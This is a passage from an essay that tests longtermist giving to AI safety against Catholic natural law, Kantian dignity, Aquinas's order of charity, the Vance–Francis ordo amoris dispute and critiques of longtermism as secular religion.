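But he does need some sense of how bad it would be to drown and how little it matters to lose a coffee. Grisez grants this, writing that people decide by feeling what they would not want done to them, and that fairness then requires them to apply the result to others as well as to themselves. Applying the rule therefore involves comparison by feeling. This doesn't justify the longtermist's arithmetic, because few people have any settled feeling about a one-in-100-million chance of anything. Still, the theory can allow budgets and triage only because people can compare burdens well enough to be fair, so a new natural lawyer can't claim that all such comparison is meaningless.

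### McCormick's reply

McCormick thought that people plainly do weigh goods that have no common measure. Nations that go to war for freedom, for example, accept deaths for its sake. "Somehow or other, in fear and trembling, we commensurate," he wrote, and he added that life commitments and vocations make this easier.

Grisez replies in *Christian Moral Principles* that people arrive at such a ranking by choosing, so it cannot guide their choice. A country that has gone to war for liberty, for example, will afterwards call war the lesser evil. A method of moral judgement has to tell people what is right before they choose, and a reason found afterwards is a rationalisation. Grisez also thought it strange that McCormick came to rely on spontaneous moral instinct, since the theory's advocates had promised better reasons than the Church's.

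On Grisez's account, a longtermist who finds the far future overwhelmingly important has already committed herself to it and mistakes that commitment for a quantity in the options. Some longtermist figures, such as Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of what spending on AI safety achieves, do rest on judgement, but it is a judgement of fact that future events could show to be wrong. Grisez's charge concerns judgements of value, and the longtermist can turn it against him. If people rank liberty and life only by choosing, it is hard to explain how a country could discover that it had been wrong to think its liberty worth a war, unless it had broken some other norm.

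Grisez accepts that goods can be ranked in some ways. Money ranks below what it buys, moral good ranks above moral evil, and for a Christian nothing matters more than union with God. But none of these rankings helps to compare two morally acceptable ways of spending money on human life.

### How a new natural lawyer might decide the donor's choice

No new natural lawyer appears to have written about effective altruism or longtermism. Their public work has addressed other topics, and Arc of the Universe's *Natural Law Defended Anew* mentions marriage, nuclear deterrence, lying and the death penalty. The nearest treatment is a Thomist paper, *80,000 Hours for the Common Good* (2021), which remarks that Catholics have written little about effective altruism and finds much to like in it. Like effective altruists, Aquinas wanted alms to go where need is greatest, and he thought it wrong to lavish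 them on people whose needs others had already met. The paper nonetheless concludes that the movement's habit of adding up benefits prevents any deeper agreement.

Under the norms of Grisez and his colleagues, neither of the donor's gifts is forbidden in itself. If she picks the second option, she doesn't choose anybody's death, although she accepts the deaths of the thousand as a side effect. She must still ask whether she accepts them fairly and whether she has commitments that settle the matter. If she runs a malaria charity, she should spend her donors' money on malaria, because they gave it for that purpose. If she has made AI safety her life's work, her vocation is a good reason to support it. Grisez treats such commitments as morally binding. His example is a man tempted to leave his wife for his secretary, who can settle the question by remembering his marriage.

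Grisez illustrates unfairness with a physician who prescribes his patients a harsh treatment that he would never approve for his own family. The same test for the donor is whether she would still choose the second option if her sister were among the thousand. If not, she is asking strangers to bear a loss that she would refuse for her own family, unless she owes her sister something that she doesn't owe the others. Many donors would fail this test, and for them fairness favours the thousand.

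A thoroughgoing longtermist would pass the test, because she would let her sister die too. Incommensurability gives no reason against her choice either, because if the goods can't be compared, nobody can show that bednets do more good than AI safety, or the reverse. She may give to AI safety, but she has no grounds for telling a donor who saves the thousand that he has made a mistake.

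## Human dignity as something without a price

The case against adding up goods is weakest when a longtermist counts only lives, but an older objection, from human dignity, applies directly to counting lives. Its philosophical form comes from Immanuel Kant, who in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* imagines an ideal community of rational beings in which everything has either a price or a dignity. A thing has a price if something else can replace it as an equivalent, and a dignity if it has no equivalent. Skill and hard work have a market price, while wit and a lively imagination have an "affective price", since people enjoy them without needing them. Kant ascribes dignity to morality, and to humanity so far as it is capable of morality. He puts dignity "infinitely far above all price" and thinks that bringing it into a computation with prices violates its holiness.

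Kant argues that rational beings must have worth beyond comparison because they make for themselves the moral law that gives everything its worth. Walden (2020), in *Incomparable Numbers*, accepts the conclusion but thinks the argument fails, since worth could depend on lawgivers without their being incomparable. He argues instead that comparing the value of two things commits people to exchanging them on some terms. Someone who calls myrrh more valuable than frankincense, for example, must be willing to trade one for the other at some rate, or the ranking means nothing. Such exchanges make no sense within a friendship, because a friendship with somebody else would be a different friendship. Walden extends the point to persons in general and holds that moral reasoning cannot rely even on the claim that two people have equal value. If he is right, longtermists are already mistaken when they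 say that a future life is worth as much as a present one, before they add up any lives. But his view also prevents anyone from using people's equal worth to argue that saving a thousand people is better than saving one, and most critics of longtermism would want to say that it is better.

### The Catholic version

The Vatican's doctrinal office gave the fullest recent statement of the Catholic view. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Declaration “Dignitas Infinita” on Human Dignity* (2024) opens with the claim that every human person has "an infinite dignity", which holds in every circumstance. The Dicastery separates four senses of the word:

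- Ontological dignity belongs to people simply because they exist and God loves them. Nobody can lose it.
- Moral dignity depends on how people use their freedom, and they can lose it.
- Social dignity depends on living conditions, which extreme poverty makes unworthy of a person.
- Existential dignity is a matter of whether people experience their own lives as worthy.

Only ontological dignity is infinite. The Dicastery gives three grounds for it: God made every person in his image, Christ took on human nature, and God calls everyone to eternal communion with him.

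Kant and the Dicastery disagree about who has dignity. Kant ties it to the capacity for morality, so a machine with that capacity would presumably have it. The Dicastery requires only membership of the human species, and it rejects any test of reasoning ability because such a test would exclude unborn children and some people with mental disabilities. The largest longtermist estimates rely partly on conscious digital minds, which on the Catholic view could be good creatures but would not have human dignity.

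In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV writes that people neither earn their dignity nor need to justify it. He finds the idea that they must do so especially insidious, because it leads to valuing efficient people more than others. He adds that "it is individuals that matter", and that political programmes for a population are worthless unless actual people flourish. A longtermist who wants many people to have good lives can agree with that.

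Leo's account of the common good is harder for the donor to accept. In the 1960s, the Second Vatican Council defined the common good as the social conditions that help people reach fulfilment. Leo adds that it is not the sum of individual benefits, because living and working together produces a good that no such sum contains. The donor's billion lives in expectation are such a sum, so they are not the common good in this sense. They might still count for something, and extinction would destroy the common good as well. Leo is criticizing people who think that pursuing private interests will benefit everyone. Neither he nor the Dicastery discusses longtermism, so the applications below extend their teaching.

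### Why dignity cannot be one more input

A longtermist may offer to include dignity in her calculation. Suppose an official could lower the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point, saving a billion lives in expectation, if she imprisoned a hundred innocent engineers. If she counts each wrongful imprisonment as badly as 10,000 deaths, the hundred imprisonments weigh as much as a million deaths, so she orders them. If she counted each one as 10 million deaths, the two sides would balance, but a larger estimate of the future population would again favor imprisonment.

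Giving a violation of dignity a weight in an expected-value calculation fixes how many lives can make up for it, which is what Kant means by a price. The future longtermists describe could contain enough lives to exceed almost any such number. The objection would stand even if an official chose the weight with great care. To avoid having a price, dignity has to rule out an order that violates it before she compares her options. Greaves and MacAskill accept something close to this for the gravest acts.

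### What "infinite" means

Some Catholics disliked the opening line of the Declaration. Feser (2024), a Catholic philosopher, argues that "dignity" means worthiness, excellence or honour, and that on any natural reading only God has these infinitely. The journalist Diane Montagna quotes Aquinas: "God alone is of infinite dignity". Lawler (2024), in *Infinite dignity and its enemies*, says it makes no sense to ask what infinity minus five is. These critics take "infinite" to describe an amount. It could also mean that persons rank above all other goods, or that respect for them has no exceptions. Each of these readings leads to a different choice for the donor.

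### Infinite value

In *How Infinitely Valuable Could a Person Be?*, Durham and Pruss report an argument by the philosophers Andrew Bailey and Josh Rasmussen that persons have infinite value. People differ in usefulness, as a lung specialist and a layperson do during a pandemic, yet many believe that everyone's overall worth is the same. If each person had the same finite worth in themselves, the specialist's greater usefulness would make her overall worth greater. But adding usefulness to an infinite worth leaves the total unchanged. A Catholic might welcome this argument because it explains why achievement cannot raise anybody's worth.

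Durham and Pruss also show that if each life has infinite value, two lives are worth no more than one, because twice infinity is still infinity. On this view, a general who can win a war by bombing either 10 soldiers or 10,000 has no reason to prefer the smaller number, and a nuclear war that left a single survivor would destroy no value. Probabilities stop mattering too, because any fraction of infinity is infinite. A lifeguard with a 99 per cent chance of saving ten swimmers might as well try instead to save one swimmer with a 1 per cent chance of success.

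The donor's two gifts therefore have the same expected value, as does spending the money on lottery tickets in the hope of buying bednets with the winnings. Infinite value defeats both the longtermist's argument for the second gift and the argument for saving the thousand.

Durham and Pruss assume that a person's value ends at death, and they note that this may be false if there is an afterlife. For a Catholic it is false, because the dead keep their infinite value. Murder would then destroy none of that value, so it must be wrong for some other reason.

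### Strict priority over other goods

Durham and Pruss prefer hyperreal numbers, which extend ordinary numbers to include infinite ones that still obey the usual arithmetic. Ten times an infinite value is then larger than that value, and a 1 per cent chance of it is worth less. A human life can therefore outrank any number of goats while ten lives still outrank one. This gives sensible answers in the cases of both the general and the lifeguard.

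If each life has an infinite value M, the donor still gets the longtermist's answer. The thousand lives are worth 1,000 M and, on Riedener's population figures, the second option is worth a billion M. That is a million times more, the same ratio as when lives had ordinary value. The longtermist's answer also becomes more demanding, because no amount of any lesser good can now count against it. A city with some small chance of preventing a death would have to close its theatres if that paid for the attempt. Catholics who say that persons stand above all things may have this ranking in mind, but it does not help them against longtermism. They would have to argue separately that merely possible people don't belong in the sum.

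In *The dignity of humanity*, Bader gives the general reason why both readings fail to protect anyone. An infinite value can stop people from trading a person for things, but not from trading one person for others. He quotes Robert Nozick's remark that if Kant had thought of dignity as a value to promote, he would have told people to minimise the use of humanity merely as a means. Kant instead told each person not to use humanity merely as a means.

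### A limit on how to treat persons

Bader concludes that dignity is a status. He relies on Kant's distinction between ends that people bring about, such as happiness, and ends that exist before anyone acts, such as persons. Kant describes an end of the second kind as one "never to be acted against", and it makes no sense to produce as much of such an end as possible. A judge respects the right to a fair trial by conducting each trial fairly, and she would not respect it more by arranging more trials.

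This is also the best reading of the Catholic texts. O'Neill, in *Do Human Beings Have Infinite Dignity?*, suggests that human beings have "a finite dignity infinitely", meaning that it holds always and in every case. That would answer Feser, since it gives nobody the dignity of God. Leo XIV explains "infinite" in a similar way, saying that God's love is infinite and unconditional, so nothing can erase it. John Paul II, from whom the Dicastery took the phrase "infinite dignity", was telling people with disabilities that no impairment takes their dignity away. The Dicastery also writes of an "immeasurable value", which by itself could suggest a very large quantity, but ontological dignity cannot grow or shrink. Neither malaria nor a bednet changes how much dignity a child has. Her dignity is a reason to help her, and the help improves her health and living conditions.

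Both of the donor's gifts are permissible under this limit. If she chooses the second option, she does not use the thousand as a means, because their deaths contribute nothing to her plan and she would be glad if somebody else saved them. If she chooses the first, she does not disrespect people who are never conceived. But she cannot claim that the future contains more dignity because it contains more people. A longtermist can answer that she was counting good lives, which people can increase, and never appealed to dignity. The limit allows that calculation as long as she uses it only to choose among permissible ways of helping.

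It does exclude some ways of pursuing the same goal. Leo warns that people who see humanity as something to perfect or surpass may come to justify "necessary sacrifices" by the most vulnerable for the sake of the species. He is discussing transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings with technology. His warning would apply to a government that tested dangerous systems on poor communities to benefit future generations. It applies less well to the donor, because she withholds a gift but takes nothing from the thousand.

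### What governments pay to prevent a death

Governments routinely assign a monetary value to small changes in the risk of death. Suppose 100,000 people each face a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, and each would pay $142 to eliminate that risk. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets it at $14.2 million for studies that use 2025 as their base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

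If infinite dignity means infinite value, this figure is infinitely too low, but no other figure could guide the department either. If dignity instead gives lives strict priority over things with a price, the figure is also unacceptable, because officials use it to weigh deaths against shorter journeys and cheaper goods. They could still compare the cost of different ways to save lives, since a fixed budget forces them to choose.

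If dignity is understood as a limit, putting a dollar value on a statistical life is mostly innocent. The figure records what people will pay to make their own lives a little safer, and nobody accepts $14.2 million in exchange for a particular person. The practice would offend dignity if a manufacturer used the figure to justify hiding a fatal defect because compensation cost less than repairs, and it might do so if officials used different figures to rank people. In February 2026 the US consumer-safety agency withdrew its guidance that valued a child's statistical life at twice an adult's, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. A doubled figure may simply reflect that parents pay more for their children's safety, rather than a judgement that children are worth more.

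In *Human Lives Have Intrinsic Worth* (Cato Unbound, 2019), the philosopher Agnes Callard responds to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued for spending less on medical care for people with few years left because he judged their lives to be worth less. Cowen then treated the allocation of money as separate from what it implies about human dignity. Callard replies that he cannot separate them, because his argument for the allocation depends on that judgement of worth.

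Refusing to name a figure for the value of a life does not avoid the problem, because, as Holm points out in *The Contested Value of Life*, most valuations are implicit in rules and budgets. An agency that rejects a $20 million barrier expected to save one life has shown that it will not pay that much to save one. *Is valuing life undervaluing it?* adds that everyone accepts small risks for minor pleasures, and that people who keep lives out of the calculation may end up giving them no weight.

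If the American figure were applied to everyone now alive, the donor's thousand lives would be valued at $14.2 billion and the second option, with at most a hundred present lives, at up to $1.42 billion. Both sums far exceed the few million dollars the gift would cost, so a government that used the figure worldwide would probably pay for both options.

### Which danger to address first

An obvious objection to treating dignity as a limit is that it only rules out certain ways of treating people. A donor deciding whether malaria or AI should come first already knows that she may not kill or enslave anybody, so the limit doesn't help her choose.

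The reply is right about the limit taken alone. Bader himself argues that no single value could explain both the duty to respect people and the duty to help them, since respect is owed to what exists and help aims to change how things are. He derives both duties from Kant's requirement to act only on principles that could hold for everyone, and dignity determines who counts as "everyone". The resulting duty to help is a duty towards people in need. It requires a donor to help someone, but not to find the gift that does the most good. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, argues that numbers can matter without adding lives together, so a defender of dignity need not be indifferent between saving one person and saving many.

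Catholics can say more, because the Dicastery derives the Church's commitment to the weak from dignity itself. It writes that people are even more "worthy" of respect and love when they are weak or suffering. This favours the thousand, whose need is certain and present, but the argument relies on the option for the poor, and the strength of that option is disputed.

Dignity gives firmer guidance to people who create a danger than to people who might relieve it. A company that knowingly exposes everyone to a chance of death for its own profit, without their consent, is arguably using them as means. Its first duty is to stop, and it cannot excuse itself by funding bednets. The people building the systems that worry the donor do not share her freedom to choose between two good causes.

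## The order of charity: owing more to those who are near

A donor who respects everyone's dignity still has to decide whom to help first. Long before longtermism, Christian theologians taught that charity, the love of God and neighbour, has an order (*ordo amoris*, "the order of love"), and that a person owes more to some people than to others. Longtermists start instead from impartial concern, under which a stranger in the year 3000 matters as much as someone next door.

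### Augustine's lottery

Augustine (354–430), a North African bishop, holds in *On Christian Doctrine* that everyone deserves equal love. But since nobody can do good to everyone, he advises each person to attend first to those whom "the accidents of time, or place, or circumstance" have brought close. He imagines a man who has plenty of something but can give it to only one of two people who lack it. If neither has a stronger claim from need or relationship, the man can do nothing fairer than draw lots. Augustine treats nearness as the result of such a lot, so it decides whom to help first.

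On Augustine's account, the neighbour matters no more than the stranger, and helping the neighbour first is a fair way to divide a task too large for any one person. Effective altruists could accept this and reply that someone who knows where need is greatest doesn't have to choose by lot. Augustine partly agrees, since he draws lots only between people with equal claims. He also counts time among the accidents that bring some people closer to us than others. This gives people who are alive together a reason to look after one another first, without implying that later people deserve less love.

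### Aquinas on nearness, need and the common good

In *The Summa Theologica*, Aquinas bases closeness on an order of charity that places God first, then one's own soul, then one's neighbour, then one's own body. By placing one's own soul above one's neighbour, he means that nobody should sin even to free someone else from sin. He admires people who accept bodily harm for a friend.

Some theologians before Aquinas held that Christians should feel equal affection for everybody and vary only the help they give. Aquinas calls this unreasonable, because affection ought to match duty. Christians wish everyone the same good, eternal happiness, but they should love some people more intensely, because the intensity depends on the person who loves, and each of us is more closely united to some people than to others. We also love relatives and compatriots in more ways than strangers, since kinship and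 citizenship add other friendships to charity. Someone may wish a saint a greater reward and still love his own brother more warmly.

Aquinas ranks these ties differently depending on the matter at hand. Kin come first in matters of nature, including the necessities of life. Fellow citizens come first in civic matters, and comrades come first on the battlefield, where a soldier therefore obeys his officer before his father.

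In *Question 31. Beneficence* of the same work, he turns to practical help and argues that people should do the most good to those closest to them, other things being equal, just as fire heats most what is next to it. But a man should help a stranger in extreme need before his own father, if his father's need is less urgent. Where one person is closer and another is in greater want, Aquinas thinks no general rule can settle the matter and leaves it to "the judgment of a prudent man". The common good can also override closeness. A soldier helps a comrade he has never met rather than a kinsman on the other side, because he is serving his whole country. On almsgiving, Aquinas adds that a person who is more useful to the community may come before a relative, especially a distant one in no urgent need.

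However, while explaining why love has a different order in heaven, where nobody needs help, Aquinas writes that in this life each person must help those close to him "no matter what be the nature of their distress". Taken alone, that would leave the stranger with no claim. The passage on beneficence is the better guide, because there he directly addresses the conflict between closeness and need.

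### The quarrel between Vance and Francis

In January 2025 J. D. Vance, the American vice president and a Catholic, described the order of love, or *ordo amoris*, to the Fox News host Sean Hannity as "a very Christian concept". According to RealClearReligion's *Ordering Our Loves for the Good of All* (2025), he listed family, neighbour, community and fellow citizens, then said that "after that you can focus and prioritize the rest of the world". He also accused the far left of inverting the order. Word on Fire, a Catholic site that sided with Vance, reports that Rory Stewart, a former British minister, called this "less Christian and more pagan tribal". Vance told him to google "ordo amoris", an exchange also recounted in The Irish Times' *JD Vance is right about this* (2025). The American Spectator's *The Vice President and the ‘Ordo Amoris’* notes that Vance acknowledged a duty of charity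 to strangers.

In his *Letter to the Bishops of the United States of America* of 10 February 2025, which is chiefly about mass deportations, Pope Francis accepts that a nation may defend itself against violent criminals and regulate migration, but not "through the privilege of some and the sacrifice of others". He writes that "Christian love is not a concentric expansion of interests", and that Christians find the true *ordo amoris* by meditating on the Good Samaritan. In that parable, a traveller from a despised people stops for a man whom robbers have left half dead, after a priest and a Levite have walked past. Francis does not name Vance, though some sources in Rome told America Magazine that they read the paragraph as a direct reply to him. New Ideal's *Vance's Twisted Christianity Is No Alternative to the Left's Morality* mentions that Cardinal Robert Prevost, who became Leo XIV that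 May, had shared two articles critical of Vance. One post, quoted in Seeking Virtue and Wisdom's *St Augustine’s On Christian Teaching and JD Vance, Order of Love*, said "Jesus doesn't ask us to rank our love for others".

Catholics disagreed about who had interpreted Aquinas correctly. RealClearReligion's *JD Vance is Right About the ‘Ordo Amoris’* (2025) defends the vice president, arguing that Christians should love those near them more fervently. R. R. Reno, the editor of the religious journal *First Things*, also endorsed Vance's view. The theologian Stephen J. Pope (2025), in *The problem with JD Vance’s theology of ‘ordo amoris’*, objects that Vance was using the doctrine to justify cancelling or suspending almost all American foreign aid. According to a survey of the debate by Contending Modernities, the theologian Tisha Rajendra argued that Aquinas lets dire need shape priorities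 even when the needy are neither relatives nor compatriots.

Vance was right that Aquinas ranks loves, and the line Prevost shared is wrong if it is meant as an account of Aquinas. Vance could also have cited the passage on alms, where Aquinas tells each person to provide first for himself, next for those in his charge, and then for others out of what remains. But people in one's charge are a household, not 340 million compatriots, and Aquinas also requires the giver to help anyone in extreme need whom nobody else will help. Vance's critics read Aquinas better on this last duty, which Vance's "after that" leaves out and which matters most for foreign aid.

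Francis's letter is less useful as an interpretation of Aquinas, since he doesn't explain how love open to all fits with a parent's duty to her own child. *Hey Pope Francis critic! Was that letter addressed to you?*, a post on a Catholic University of America blog, calls the passage "potentially more confusing than clarifying". The Samaritan in the parable ignored the barrier between peoples, but he was also on the same road as the wounded man, which is the kind of chance connection Augustine had in mind. The parable therefore shows that a foreigner can be a neighbour, but leaves open whether someone living a thousand years from now can be one.

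### Partiality and the donor

Before he wrote *The Precipice*, Toby Ord defended impartial giving to a partly Christian readership in a chapter of *God, the Good, and Utilitarianism*, a volume of discussion between Christians and utilitarians. He starts from Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. It would be wrong for a passer-by to let her drown to keep his clothes clean. Singer's principle is that people ought to prevent something bad when they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Ord lists the differences between saving the child and giving to an aid charity, including physical distance, cultural distance and the presence of other possible rescuers, and finds it unclear why any should be decisive.

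His list omits distance in time. He also stresses that Singer's principle requires people only to prevent bad things, and that providing good things may still go beyond duty. A Christian can accept this about the pond without accepting a duty to bring about happy lives in the far future.

Christian writers on effective altruism mostly look for a middle course. Effective Altruism for Christians' *A Christian effective altruist approach to partiality* weighs verses about providing for one's family and fellow believers against the Good Samaritan, the offer of the gospel to all nations, and the belief in one God for all people. It concludes that a strongly partial ethics lacks sufficient justification. The same group's *Four steps for toning down partiality* notes that Singer supported his own mother when she had Alzheimer's disease. It accepts that some partiality is legitimate but argues that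 people claim it too often. Juicy Ecumenism's Protestant critique, *Christianity Versus Effective Altruism* (2023), agrees that Christians must love foreigners but objects that the Bible assigns people different spheres of responsibility.

Eric Gregory, a professor of religion at Princeton, has worked on this question for years. He was already writing a book on the Good Samaritan when the Boisi Center (2013) interviewed him, and Princeton University's *Eric Gregory* gives its tentative title as *What Do We Owe Strangers?* He studies humanitarian aid in light of secular and religious ideas of global justice, so he treats the parable as relevant to institutions as well as individuals.

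*80,000 Hours for the Common Good* goes furthest towards reconciling the two sides. It argues that, for Aquinas, closeness gives people a real claim to our help but matters less than how great their need is, and that effective altruists can treat what people owe their families as money that was never available for altruism. The first point is slightly too strong, because Aquinas refuses to give a general rule. The second seems right, and it matters for the donor's choice, because Aquinas expects people to give from what their households don't need. Neither of the donor's gifts is for her family, so the part of the doctrine that Vance emphasised hardly affects her.

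She could try to count her family's safety in favour of the second option, since it would make them a little safer too. Suppose she has four close relatives, so that the gift gives five people, including herself, one more chance in 100 million of being saved. Suppose also that she turns nearness into a numerical weight, which Aquinas never does. If only people now alive count, the second option still falls at least 900 lives short of the first. To make up that difference, she would have to value each of the five as highly as 18 billion strangers, more than twice the number of people alive. The order of charity favours the thousand, who are strangers in extreme need, unless the people of the far future have a claim that competes with theirs.

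### Distance in time

Aquinas's reasons for a parent's special love give future people a weaker claim on us as family with each generation, even though they are our descendants and he regards ties of origin as the most stable. He thinks parents love a child as part of themselves, know that the child is theirs, and have loved for a long time. Forty generations back, a person's family tree has about a trillion places, far more than the number of people who have ever lived, so the same ancestors must fill many of them. Likewise, anyone alive today who has descendants a thousand years from now will probably share most of them with everyone else. We are therefore about as close to any family of the year 3000 as to a stranger today.

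Aquinas does give strangers a claim on our charity. A distant village comes after our neighbors in ordinary matters but before them in an emergency. The same would be true of the people of the year 3000 if distance in time were like distance in space, but unlike the villagers, they do not yet exist.

Aquinas describes charity as a kind of friendship founded on a happiness that friends can share, and beneficence as carrying out the good that one friend wishes another. Someone who is never conceived cannot be a friend in this sense. Aquinas also limits the duty of almsgiving to cases where the need is "evident and urgent", nobody else is likely to meet it, and the giver has a surplus. The needs of future people are not evident, though a longtermist can fairly add that only people alive now can meet a danger that has to be met now.

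Aquinas also considers someone who keeps his surplus because he may need it one day. He answers that such a person should judge by what probably and generally happens, since planning for every possible case would be worrying about tomorrow, which Jesus forbade. This remark about household savings applies only partly to AI. The surveyed experts' estimates of the risk are too high to treat it as a remote possibility, but the chance that a particular donor's gift will make the difference is remote.

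A secular argument reaches a similar conclusion about whose claims count. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) lists four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, bring suffering or death to existing people, and cause psychological trauma. She takes a contractualist view, on which acts are wrong when people could reasonably reject the principles that allow them, and concludes that only the last two reasons count. Killing everybody would still be a terrible wrong, but it would be a wrong to the people who died.

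Charity can act for people who do not yet exist, provided that they will exist. The argument that charity is owed only to actual persons therefore goes too far if it excludes everyone not yet born. Couples furnish a nursery before the birth, grandparents save for grandchildren not yet conceived, and cities build reservoirs to last a century. A builder who skimps on a school's foundations wrongs the pupils hurt when it collapses, even if they were born after he retired. Aquinas himself accepts Saint Paul's principle that parents should save for their children.

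*80,000 Hours for the Common Good* finds a broader precedent in Aquinas, who, on its reading, lets people limit their almsgiving in order to leave the future as good as the present. In the article it cites, Aquinas makes the narrower claim that a giver should keep enough for his household to live decently and meet the ordinary events of life, and he does not mention later centuries.

All these examples take the existence of future people for granted. A nursery benefits the child who later sleeps in it, but if no child is born, nobody has been wronged. The Catholic Church honours priests and nuns who have no children, and it does not accuse them of failing the descendants they might have had. So the counter-argument, like the option for the poor, supports improving the lives of future people, within the limits of what anyone can foresee, but it does not show that charity is owed to 10¹⁷ people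 who may never be born. A Catholic may still oppose extinction on other grounds. In *Human extinction from a Thomist perspective*, Riedener (2022) argues that by driving itself extinct humanity would completely fail to fulfil its God-given nature, which is a failing towards God and not towards the unborn.

*Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*, by the Durham priest who sympathises with longtermism, looks instead for a sense of moral connection with our descendants. In Aquinas's terms, he is trying to make the distant near. This may help with motivation, a hard problem for longtermists. But Aquinas thinks that affection should follow the ties and duties people actually have, and vividly imagining the year 3000 doesn't create any.

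### Developer, government, citizen and parent

The 2025 dispute was about migrants and foreign aid, so applying it to AI is an extension. Aquinas holds that a man should ordinarily pay his debts before he spends anything on those close to him, unless their need is desperate. By this reasoning, a developer that exposes people to a danger owes them protection as a debt, wherever they live, and can't rank them behind its investors or its country. The order of charity justifies favoring fellow citizens when sharing out civic benefits, but it doesn't permit a company to put foreigners at risk for its fellow citizens' sake, even if the company sincerely believes it has to build a dangerous system before a foreign rival does.

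Governments are responsible for a particular people, which continues as its members change. They may therefore spend on AI safety for citizens not yet born, just as they build reservoirs for them, and may put their own population first. They still owe help to foreigners in extreme need, and the richer they are, the harder it is to claim they have no surplus. They have no duty to maximise the number of people who will ever live.

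A citizen's part is smaller, mostly voting, paying taxes and giving. She may press for safer AI as a civic matter, and she should judge AI policy by what it does for people who are alive or will foreseeably be born. If she has money to spare and knows of a child who will die without it, Aquinas gives her more reason to help that child than to protect people in a distant century.

Parents have the clearest duty to those who are near. A father who neglects his daughter because he is trying to save billions of future people has the order of charity wrong, however good his estimates are. But she may live to see 2100, and he can hardly care for her without caring what kind of world she will live in. If he thinks AI has even a 1 per cent chance of killing her, he has as strong a reason to act as he would for any other danger of that size in her life, even if he doesn't consider the distant future.

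## Longtermism as a substitute for religious hope

People can worry about future generations without a theory of where history is going, but longtermists have something closer to one. They see a dangerous period that humanity may not survive and, if it does, an immense future. Several critics call this an eschatology, the theological term for teaching about death, judgment and the final state of the world. Secular critics think longtermism is dangerous because it works like a religion, while Christian critics think it is a bad replacement for Christianity.

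### Torres's secular version

Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas, grew up evangelical and lost that faith. Transhumanism then filled "a religion-shaped hole", Torres says in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). After writing about AI alongside some of the best-known transhumanists, Torres abandoned transhumanism too. In Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), Torres compares longtermism to a secular religion that worships "future value", and quotes Thomas Moynihan, a historian at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who had written approvingly of a "secularised doctrine of salvation".

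Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru later broadened the criticism. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Supporters of the first four hope people will remake themselves with technology, and rationalism is a community devoted to better reasoning. Gebru and Torres's main paper, published in 2024, chiefly claims that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people in all areas, has roots in eugenics, judging by its subtitle and the summary on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR.

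In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that some twentieth-century atheists missed the meaning and hope that religion offers, so they invented a faith in which people build heaven for themselves. In this faith, technology supplies eternal life, and those who die too early can have their bodies frozen in the hope of a kind of resurrection. AGI takes the role of God if it solves everyone's problems and of a demon if it turns on its makers. Torres also compares the singularity, the moment when AI overtakes human intelligence, to the Rapture, when some Christians expect Jesus to carry believers up to heaven. Fears of an AI apocalypse correspond to the Last Judgment. Many adherents believe that they are saving the world, and Torres cites MacAskill's advice to do so by working on Wall Street rather than for a charity, and then giving the money away.

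Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* offers a Jewish version of the comparison: it compares the fear of superintelligent AI with the war of Gog and Magog, the ordeal that comes before the messianic age.

These parallels fit longtermism less well than they fit the other movements in the bundle. In Jewish and Christian teaching, the final troubles lead to redemption, and God guarantees the outcome. For a longtermist, extinction and a good future are alternatives, and nobody guarantees either. Expected-value reasoning would be pointless if the outcome were guaranteed. The parallels involving frozen bodies and eternal life come from transhumanism, whereas Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate of the future population requires only that ordinary people keep living on Earth for about a million years. Some effective altruists therefore reply that Torres is blaming longtermism for a technological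 utopianism that certain early longtermists held.

Many effective altruists pledge a tenth of their income, which looks like a tithe, but the pledge began as a way to fight global poverty and does not require donors to consider the far future. The movement's sense of mission is its closest parallel to religion. Around the time of its 2015 conference, Kerry Vaughan said that effective altruism "could be the last social movement we ever need," which sounds messianic.

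### The Christian versions

Vaughan's remark comes from Religion & Liberty Online's *How Eschatology Affects Effective Altruism*, by Joe Carter, a Protestant pastor writing for the Acton Institute, a think tank that defends free markets on religious grounds. Carter likes much of effective altruism, including the idea of earning a high salary to give most of it away, but he objects that beliefs about the end times have begun to direct the money. He points out that nonreligious people can hold such beliefs too, and cites the singularity as an example. He quotes the journalist Dylan Matthews, who reported that several people at the conference called global poverty a "rounding error" compared with the risk of extinction.

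Carter argues that nobody can discard Christian doctrine and keep the morality that came with it. When a society dismantles the Christian framework of creation, fall, redemption and restoration, he says, something else has to take its place. He expects the replacement to be fragile and its builders to be very sure of themselves. He also expects Christians to go on looking after the people counted as "rounding errors".

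A review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* in *Chronicles*, an American conservative magazine, makes a harsher version of the same argument. The reviewer calls the book a "gospel" and its list of dangers "eschatological prophesies", and thinks it is popular because it meets a spiritual need in people who have dismissed God and try to fill his absence with things of their own making. The review is most persuasive when the reviewer, a former Oxford philosopher who once held similar views, admits to having been flattered, as an intellectual, by the scale of the world's problems and the thought of being the person to solve them. It ends by telling effective altruists to repent and then start a family, help at a soup kitchen or take up beekeeping.

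The idea that longtermism replaces a lost religious faith cannot explain every case, because some effective altruists are Christians and have groups of their own. It may still describe some individuals, including Torres, by their own account.

### Ratzinger and the future that nobody reaches

Piotr Wygnański, the Durham priest who sympathises with longtermism, uses eschatology for a different purpose. In a 2024 article in *New Blackfriars*, he asks why warnings about nuclear war, climate change and AI have changed people's behaviour so little. He thinks secular ethics can supply arguments for protecting future people but has trouble motivating anyone to make the sacrifices required.

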